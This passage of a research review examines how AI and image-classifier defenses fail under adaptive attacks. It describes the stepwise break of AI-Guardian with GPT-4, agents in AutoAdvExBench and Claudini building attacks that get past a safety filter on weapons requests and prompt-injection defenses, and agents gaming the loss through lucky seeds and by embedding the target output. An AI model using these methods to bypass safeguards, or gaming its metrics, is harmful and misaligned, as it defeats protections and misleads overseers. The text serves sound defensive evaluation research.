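Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which requests got past each. They could not distinguish the correlation for any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from the 0.62 they had found for two runs of one attack. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard. The comparison is imprecise, and it involves requests rather than identical attack texts, so 0.62 can't simply go into the formula. When they attacked all seven safeguards together, more attacks got through than the separate measurements implied. The combined safeguards also wrongly refused 83% of harmless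 prompts, compared with the 60% expected from those measurements.

The best safeguard tested, a separate model that evaluates prompts and replies, reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time, about six times as often. Testing only the first attack would have overstated the safeguard's strength.

These were old, small models, and the attacker could compute the safeguards' scores exactly, which customers of a commercial service cannot do. The result is still relevant to Anthropic's final version, which combines a detector inside the model with a filter outside it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two are more independent than those of two outside filters, but they measured this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's internal detector also separated ordinary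 harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attack designed to evade it.

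## When AI systems write the attacks, 2023 to 2026

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense. Tuning still matters, because AutoAttack can miss whatever is peculiar to a new defense. But a language model can read the defense's code and write an attack for it, which in effect automates the tuning.

### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

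In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, an early example, Carlini (2023) broke an image defense by telling GPT-4 in ordinary English what to program. GPT-4 still needed a person to direct it, but it wrote all the code apart from small corrections.

The AI-Guardian defense relies on a secret pattern that covers part of the image. Its designers trained a classifier to give the normal label when the pattern is absent and a shuffled label when it is present, so that every 7 is labeled "3", for example. The defended system pastes the pattern onto each image, classifies the result and reverses the shuffle. Attackers are allowed to study the classifier and query the full system, but they don't know the pattern, its position or the shuffle. The designers claimed 98% robustness.

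The attack recovers the three secrets one after another:

1. **The position.** Change one pixel at a time. If the system's output stays exactly the same, the pattern covers that pixel. This takes 785 queries for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels.
2. **The shuffle.** The classifier has learned to switch from each label to its shuffled partner when part of the image changes. Small changes therefore turn a 7 into its partner more easily than into any other digit.
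3. **The pattern.** Use gradient descent to find a pattern with which the classifier's answers match those of the full system.

Carlini tested each step on 100 models, and it recovered the secret every time. The complete attack, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, made the designers' own models give the chosen wrong label for 92% of images. The 8% robustness that Carlini reports presumably refers to the remaining images, although none of the images kept its correct label. The designers acknowledged that the attack works.

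Carlini had chosen AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure. According to its paper, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by 2.0, twice the range from black to white. Such an attack is in effect unlimited, and a low success rate for unlimited attacks was one of the warning signs from 2018.

GPT-4 wrote routine code well but made mistakes in the more complicated parts. At that point, the model could do the programming but still needed an expert to supply the ideas. Carlini provided them, and several attempts failed because the idea was bad. Carlini had no doubt that writing the code by hand would have been faster.

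### AutoAdvExBench

Two years later, agents could break some defenses without anyone directing them. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on defenses from published research and on simpler ones from a course. The table combines the agents' scores from July 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from a March 2025 preprint.

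| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |

These scores are probably well out of date. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test on ordinary software, Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 vulnerabilities into working attacks, each within two hours, with standard protections switched off.

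For the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected the research defenses from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. They used software to narrow these down to 1,652 that might propose a defense, then selected 211 that clearly did, had public code and differed from one another. They could get the code to run for only 46. Most of the rest needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Because some papers had several defenses or versions, the benchmark contains 51 implementations. The 24 exercises are published defenses rewritten for the course to make them easy to analyze.

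For each defense, the agent gets the code, a working version of the defended model, 1,000 test images and a limit on how much the images can be altered. It has to return 1,000 altered images that stay within the limit. The defense counts as broken if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images. A script can check this, so the benchmark doesn't need the kind of judge that makes jailbreak scores unreliable.

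A perfect score may be impossible, because some defenses work. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps slightly more than half its ordinary accuracy under the best known attacks, so it counts as unbroken by the benchmark's rule. The 37% is therefore closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, though the record of published defenses suggests that skilled people could break many more of the 51.

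The difference between exercises and research code seems to come largely from software engineering. In the preprint, the agent worked through four steps: run the defended model as a simple function, make that function differentiable, try the single-step attack FGSM, and extend it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had a working copy to attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

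The later failures had more to do with gradients. For one defense that blocked the gradient, an agent substituted the sum of the pixel values, which gives PGD a useless direction. When PGD ran but made no progress because the gradients were obfuscated, the agent never found the right fix.

The exercises also turned out to be a poor guide to performance on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 differ by only four points on the exercises but by 17 on the research defenses, so anyone following only the exercises would have missed most of the improvement. The preprint's two leading models even swapped places between the two sets. With 24 exercises and 51 research defenses, chance could explain that reversal. (The preprint is also inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving its successes on research code as both 6 and 9.)

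Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this had inflated the models' scores much, because success hardly improved when they gave the agent the paper describing the attack. Newer models may be better at using such papers, so future scores on the same defenses will be harder to interpret. The researchers also cautioned that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defense fails.

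### Claudini

Agents in AutoAdvExBench mostly apply known attacks. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) instead had agents develop better algorithms for attacking language models. They published the study in March 2026 and later updated it.

Like GCG, the algorithms add a short string of tokens to a prompt to make the model give a required output. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens of the required output, the loss is

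$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to give the target output, and it grows as that output becomes less likely. Every experiment therefore produces a precise number that an agent can try to lower without asking anyone.

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which repeated the following loop:

1. Read the log, the earlier results and the code of more than 30 published methods.
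2. Design a new algorithm and program it.
3. Run it on a few practice targets, with a fixed amount of computation and a fixed length for the added string.
4. Record the result and an idea for the next attempt.

Panfilov and colleagues then tested the algorithms on targets that the agent had not seen. The limit on computation counted arithmetic operations, so an algorithm couldn't do better just by running longer.

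One test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks whether requests are safe. The agent practised on a single harmful request. On 40 others, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best algorithm got past the filter 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. In the other test, the researchers took algorithms that agents had developed on unrelated models, where the attack had to make the model output a random string, and used them for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The best algorithm succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% after tuning.

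The March version of the study had reported much lower figures for the earlier methods, at most 10% in the first test and 56% in the second. An attack's measured strength depends on how well someone sets it up, so comparisons between attacks can change later, as comparisons between defenses can. The second test also added little to what was known about Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had already broken without using gradients. The test is better evidence that gradient attacks on text, which had been unreliable, can be made to work.

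To find out whether tuning alone would have done as well, Panfilov and colleagues used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. It ran 100 trials for each of 25 earlier methods on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. By its sixth experiment, the agent had a lower practice loss than the best of those 2,500 trials. The table, which includes the tuned versions of the earlier methods, shows the lowest average loss on unseen random strings for each of five models.

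| Model under attack | Best earlier method | Best algorithm by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 3.97 |

The agent's algorithms were clearly better on two models, but earlier methods were ahead on two others. One was Llama-2-7B, on which the agent had practised. The other was Gemma-2-2B, where a 2024 method did best. The agent had based its own best algorithms on that method. So a careful tester would still run the old attacks alongside the new ones.

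### Old parts and shortcuts

Most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. In separate runs, Claude and another company's model, Kimi K2.6, combined the same two published methods, and the resulting attacks differed essentially only in their settings. The most original parts were ways to restart a stalled search, such as replacing a few tokens at random. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect that their setup discouraged bigger ideas because the agent could only run complete attacks and could not explore smaller questions along the way.

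Combining known techniques may be enough for much of the re-analysis of defenses. The attacks on the thirteen defenses in 2020 needed no new techniques, and Carlini noted that breaking AI-Guardian required no new ideas.

The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the attack. After about 95 versions in its first run against the OpenAI filter, Claude began searching for lucky random starting points and starting each run from the previous best string. The loss on the practice request fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but these versions were no better on other requests. GPT-5.5 took eight attempts to find a shortcut for the random strings: including the required output in the starting text. This gave the lowest loss of any agent, but against Meta SecAlign the method did worse than tuned versions of earlier attacks. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left that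 method out of the main comparison.

So people still had to watch the runs, and they had also chosen the loss. Choosing the loss was the hard part of re-analyzing asymmetrical adversarial training and the dummy-class defenses, where earlier attacks had optimized the wrong objective. An agent that only gets better at lowering a given loss would have missed the mistake in both cases. AutoAdvExBench tests more of the work of breaking a defense, since the agent has to work out for itself what to attack.

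### Testing before publication

Re-analysis has usually come after publication, sometimes years later, and has depended on a few experts. Agents could change this because they are inexpensive. In early 2025, attacking one defense in AutoAdvExBench cost $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. Even at the higher price, a conference could test 100 submitted defenses for $374. Claudini's runs needed more equipment, with five graphics processors working in parallel, but the agents ran on subscriptions costing $20 to $200.

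Cheap automated tests would help authors who lack experience with attacks and ease the shortage of qualified reviewers, two problems that Carlini described in 2020. They would do less to change incentives, since authors could still stop at the first attack that fails. Reviewers could run the agent themselves, but only if the paper's code works. AutoAdvExBench reports that only 46 of its 211 selected papers had code that could be run, even after hours of effort, so requiring authors to submit a working model might help as much as a better agent.

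Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should at least withstand attacks developed in this way. This is a reasonable test for rejecting defenses, because a valid adversarial example counts against a defense no matter who or what found it. Because the agents took shortcuts, though, their examples need to be checked for validity.

Passing the test would mean much less. If everyone used the same agent, authors would adjust their defenses until the agent could no longer break them, and conferences would tend to accept defenses whose flaws it missed. An agent that reads each defense should be harder to overfit than AutoAttack, but it can miss flaws too. In early 2025, a defense could have survived all the agents in AutoAdvExBench because its authors had used an old version of TensorFlow. Running the final test with a different agent from the one used during development would help.

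*APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for agents that use tools, tried the automatic attacker from *AutoDojo* (2026) with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target model. The attacker, which generates prompt injections to test defenses, did little better than the benchmark's original attacks. Because it put too little pressure on the system, *APEX* sensibly left it out of the reported adaptive tests instead of presenting the result as evidence for the defense. The paper added that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks for this setting.

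## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the nine cases from 2015 to 2026 involve several defenses. The table lists one claim from each. Times run from publication unless otherwise noted.

| Claim | Re-tested by | How long it stood | Before | After | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (2015) | Carlini and Wagner | 8 months | 0.45% of attacks succeed | 96.4% succeed | Masked gradients, attacks older than the defense |
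| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (2018) | Athalye and colleagues | 3 days after acceptance | 80% accuracy | 30% | Masked gradients in both training and testing |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (2019) | Tramèr and colleagues | 9 months | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Gradients masked on purpose, weak black-box tests |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues (2017) | Croce and Hein, among others | Still stands | 47.04% accuracy | 44.04% | No serious error |
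| Five-layer network with a proof (2019) | Croce and colleagues | Still stands | 34.29% accuracy | 32.64%, with 32.24% proved | No serious error |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024) | Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues | 3 months, until a first attack that was itself faulty | 61.8% accuracy | 10.9% | Masked gradients |
| Meta SecAlign (2025) | Nasr and colleagues | 3 months | 2% of attacks succeed | 96% succeed | Static test set |
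| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Public contest | 5 days of the contest | No universal jailbreak | One, perhaps two | Too little testing, probably different filters |
| AI-Guardian (2023) | Carlini, using GPT-4 | 2 months after its conference | 98% robustness | 8% | Secrets that an attacker could recover |

Six of the nine claims failed, all within nine months. The result for Constitutional Classifiers is less clear, because the contest used different questions from the original test. The time to failure mostly depended on how soon a capable attacker took an interest, so it is weak evidence about the defenses themselves.

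### Why the scores were wrong

Defensive distillation and Meta SecAlign came ten years apart, but their developers made nearly the same mistake of testing with attacks devised before the defense existed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) estimates how much this matters for prompt injection by comparing the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

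PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign were among the defenses that looked best under the fixed attacks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded against them at most 50.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached success rates of 71%, 95% and 96% against the same three defenses. The models and the attackers' budgets differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an adaptive attack can still be much weaker than the best one.

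For image classifiers, masked gradients caused most of the large errors in measured robustness. An attack on such a model optimizes the right objective, but the model's gradients don't show which direction improves it, so the remedy is a better gradient estimate. In other cases, the attack optimizes the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues list this problem for five of the thirteen defenses they studied, and point out that even an all-powerful search could then fail. More steps or restarts would not have helped much against those defenses.

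Some errors were visible in the original papers. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every test image the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give identical images the same label, which is right for only about a tenth of a test set with ten equally common classes, so the reported 40% was impossible. The paper nevertheless cited the graph showing this result as evidence that its gradients were not masked, because accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed larger changes.

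Faulty code looks much like masked gradients because attacks fail in both cases. Correcting a single line of Sabre's code was enough to show the difference. Unlike the other causes, faulty scoring can make a defense look better or worse than it is, and better attacks don't correct it.

### What the surviving claims share

The network of Mądry and colleagues and the five-layer network both came with a precise limit on the attacker's changes, and outsiders could get the weights of both and attack them directly. Mądry and colleagues trained their network against a strong attack, while the five-layer network's developers proved most of its measured robustness.

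Of these features, the strong attack in training, or the proof, is probably what made these two networks robust. Many of the failed defenses also had precise threat models, and all thirteen teams in the 2020 study supplied their code. Four of the nine defenses had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018, and three of those four failed. Openness makes years of failed attacks informative, though it doesn't make a network robust. A precise threat model is needed before anyone can say that a claim has held.

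The attack used in training has to be strong against the particular network, which it was not for thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All.

The surviving claims were also modest. The claim for cascade adversarial training that held up was 16%, and the network whose robustness was proved classifies fewer than half of unaltered images correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that randomized smoothing typically certifies radii smaller than changes a person would fail to notice, and that the robustness gained from adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another.

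None of the twelve language-model defenses has a comparable record. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building such defenses on firm principles while nobody can define the attacker's goal or limit the attacker's options.

### Which defenses get attacked

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tried. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues got past all eight prompt-injection defenses they tried, each more than half the time. The attackers chose their targets, so these results don't show that nearly all defenses fail.

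The choice of which defenses to attack can bias the result in either direction. Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure, which makes a break more likely. Tramèr and colleagues included Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy because they expected it to be a strong candidate, which has the opposite effect. Carlini describes the thirteen defenses simply as ones that "looked interesting".

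Broader collections give lower figures. AutoAttack reduced the score by more than ten points for 13 of 49 models without random components (27%). The best combination of agents in AutoAdvExBench broke 37% of 51 implementations. These shares are not estimates for all defenses either, because both collections exclude defenses that the researchers could not get or run.

The 2018 study comes closest to a complete count. Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defenses that were presented at one conference as white-box robust but had no proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. But the sample covers only one year, and the conference's reviewers had probably favoured papers with high robustness scores.

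Failed attacks are probably underreported, because a researcher who spends a month trying to break a defense and fails has little to publish. Public challenges and leaderboards reduce this problem when they test every entry with the same attack and publish the result whether or not the attack succeeds.

### When the attackers are wrong

Attackers made serious mistakes in at least two of the re-tests, those of stochastic activation pruning and Ensemble Everything Everywhere, though corrected attacks later lowered both defenses' scores sharply. In both cases, someone who had worked on the defense helped uncover the mistake. Defenders have good reason to check attacks, as attackers do to check defenses. Carlini considers errors in attack evaluations less excusable than errors in defense evaluations. One likely reason is that most researchers will stop working on a defense they wrongly believe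 has failed, so the mistake may last. A defense with an inflated score remains an attractive target, so somebody may well correct the score.

### What counts as a break

"Broken" means different things in different cases. Tramèr and colleagues counted a loss of 13 points as a break, while AutoAdvExBench counts a defense as broken only if its accuracy under attack falls below half its ordinary accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues is narrowly unbroken under the second definition, but a new attack that lowered its score by another half a point would break it.

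The standard for defenses is also unusually low in machine learning. Slides by Carlini (2021), drawing on a talk by the security researcher David Evans, compare attack success rates in three fields. Cryptographers want an attacker's chance of success to be about $2^{-128}$, and call a system broken if that chance doubles to $2^{-127}$. In computer-systems security, the corresponding figures are $2^{-32}$ and $2^{-20}$. In machine learning, an attack that succeeds half the time is normal, and a defense counts as broken when the attack always succeeds.

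Even with an agreed threshold, the verdict on a defense depends on the threat model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows this for defenses meant to stop people from copying a language model, which are unrelated to defensive distillation. The copier sends questions to a company's model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, on the teacher's answers. The defense alters the answers so that they are less useful for training but still useful to customers.

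Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by the number of queries $Q$, the number of different questions $D$, and the interface, meaning what the service lets a customer send and see. They then re-tested antidistillation sampling, which nudges the teacher model towards words that should harm a student model trained on its responses. Its developers had assumed an attacker who asked each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once and trained on the responses. They had reported that, in the range where the teacher stayed useful, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy while the teacher lost 20%.

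| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes repetitive passages from the answers before training | The student regains much of the lost accuracy |
| Also asks at least twice as many queries as there are problems | Almost full recovery at the three mildest of five settings |
| Also makes every answer begin with the word "First" | About 5 points more, and almost full recovery at all five settings with enough queries |

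Deleting repetitions needs no extra access, so it counts against the original claim. The last attack works only if the service lets customers write the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek's does, but Anthropic has removed the option from its recent models. The same defense could therefore fail on one company's service and still partly work on another's. Libon and colleagues did not look for the strongest attack, so the defense may be weaker than these results suggest.

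When a claim about a defense fails, the defense may still be useful and the model may still be robust. MeanSparse did not deliver the improvement it seemed to offer, yet the best model that contains it is one of the most robust on RobustBench. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to reduce every model to 0% accuracy, and they allow that some of the ideas they defeated may improve robustness in another form.

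### What counts as progress

Croce and colleagues treat a higher score under one fixed threat model as progress. On RobustBench's main list, the best known score rose from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 73.71% for the current leader. Most of this gain is probably real, because different attacks tend to give similar scores on networks of this kind. Rando and colleagues also prefer narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, and doubt that researchers who can't make progress on those will do better on vaguer ones.

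Robustness gained under one limit on attacks may not carry over to another. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier trained to resist changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. Its accuracy was 66.65% under such changes but only 0.76% under spatial attacks, which slightly distort the picture's geometry. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in use.

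In a 2019 lecture, Carlini proposed a different standard: "Measure by how much we learn; not by how much robustness we gain." The slides match each round of failed defenses with what researchers learned from it: gradient masking in 2016, attack objectives and the transfer of adversarial examples in two rounds in 2017, and obfuscated gradients in 2018, with only question marks for 2019.

The best argument against relying on this standard came a year later, when Carlini found no new deep lesson in the failures of the thirteen defenses. Attack researchers had learned about gradient masking, but their knowledge had not enabled other people to build defenses that avoided it. Knowledge is also hard to count, so two people can disagree about how much the field has learned in the same decade. The title of Carlini's essay is a question about whether defenses are improving, and Carlini admits at the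 end that he has no answer.

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI look at how much effort an attack takes, but this means little once attackers hold the weights or somebody has published a working method. Libon and colleagues point out that a defense can also make more work for honest users. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher wrong more often, so a customer who needs correct answers has to ask again. When they allowed the attacker as many queries as such a customer would need, they estimated that the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings. A defense is therefore progress only if it adds more work for attackers than for everyone else.

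Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack in general, but they think this reflects progress against average attacks and hardly any against the worst ones.

Dai and colleagues want defenses to withstand kinds of change that their designers did not foresee, and to adapt quickly when new kinds appear. This goal is closer to what real attackers do, since they don't keep to the limits set in papers. But researchers can't test against changes that nobody has imagined, so they have to pick some known kinds as stand-ins. Once they publish the list, developers can train on it, and the test then has the same weakness as any static test set. A claim of robustness to any change at all also has no stated limits, so it lacks the threat model that Carlini and colleagues require to make a claim testable.

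The result also depends on how the tester combines the kinds of change. The classifier with 66.65% accuracy on one kind and 0.76% on another averages 34%. If the attacker can choose the kind of change for each image, the classifier's accuracy is at most 0.76%.

Some of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Carlini and colleagues note that a test of a spam filter whose attackers can't see inside it should differ from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. Rando and colleagues ask authors to say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to understand the models. For understanding the models, a score under a fixed limit seems the most useful of the four measures, because outsiders can check and revise it. Such a score is hardly available for a company's chatbot, and the attacker's cost may be the best substitute there.

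### The same pattern in privacy

Researchers who try to stop models from leaking their training data have a similar problem, since weak attacks make the leakage look too small.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defenses against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. They adapted the attack to each defense and aimed it at the most exposed records. The measured leakage rose about tenfold, and the ranking of the defenses changed completely. None of the five did as well as a carefully tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise, even though the noise was too weak for DP-SGD's formal privacy guarantee to mean anything.

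They also invented an absurd defense that passes the usual test even though it gives one person no privacy. It reveals whether that person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else's. Because the test averages over all records, in a test on 50,000 records an attacker's rate of correct detections can exceed the rate of false alarms by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points.

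In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a model's training data. They kept the standard attack but changed its loss and increased its learning rate tenfold. The table covers some of the models trained on a dataset of celebrity faces and gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person.

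| Defense | Standard attack | Best attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |

NegLS leaked the least of the eight practical defenses under the standard attack but ranked fifth under the adapted attacks. It suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows, much like the image defenses of 2018. All the defenses in the table still leaked less than the undefended model under the same attacks, so they may provide some protection. But the adaptations were simple, and a more thorough attacker might recover more.

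The scores also depended on the classifier used to recognize the faces. When Smith and colleagues replaced it with an adversarially trained one, the measured leakage of one adversarially trained model rose from 43.0% to 90.1% on the same reconstructions, while that of the undefended model fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. They treat neither classifier as correct.

These errors had also obscured a relationship between privacy and robustness. Earlier work on a few defenses had found that models that better resist adversarial examples leak more of their training data, but newer defenses seemed to be exceptions. Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship to the original defenses and used it to predict how much the others leak. With the adapted attacks and the new judge, the quality of the predictions rose from 0.598 to 0.740 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Several apparent exceptions had looked private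 mainly because the standard attack worked badly on them.
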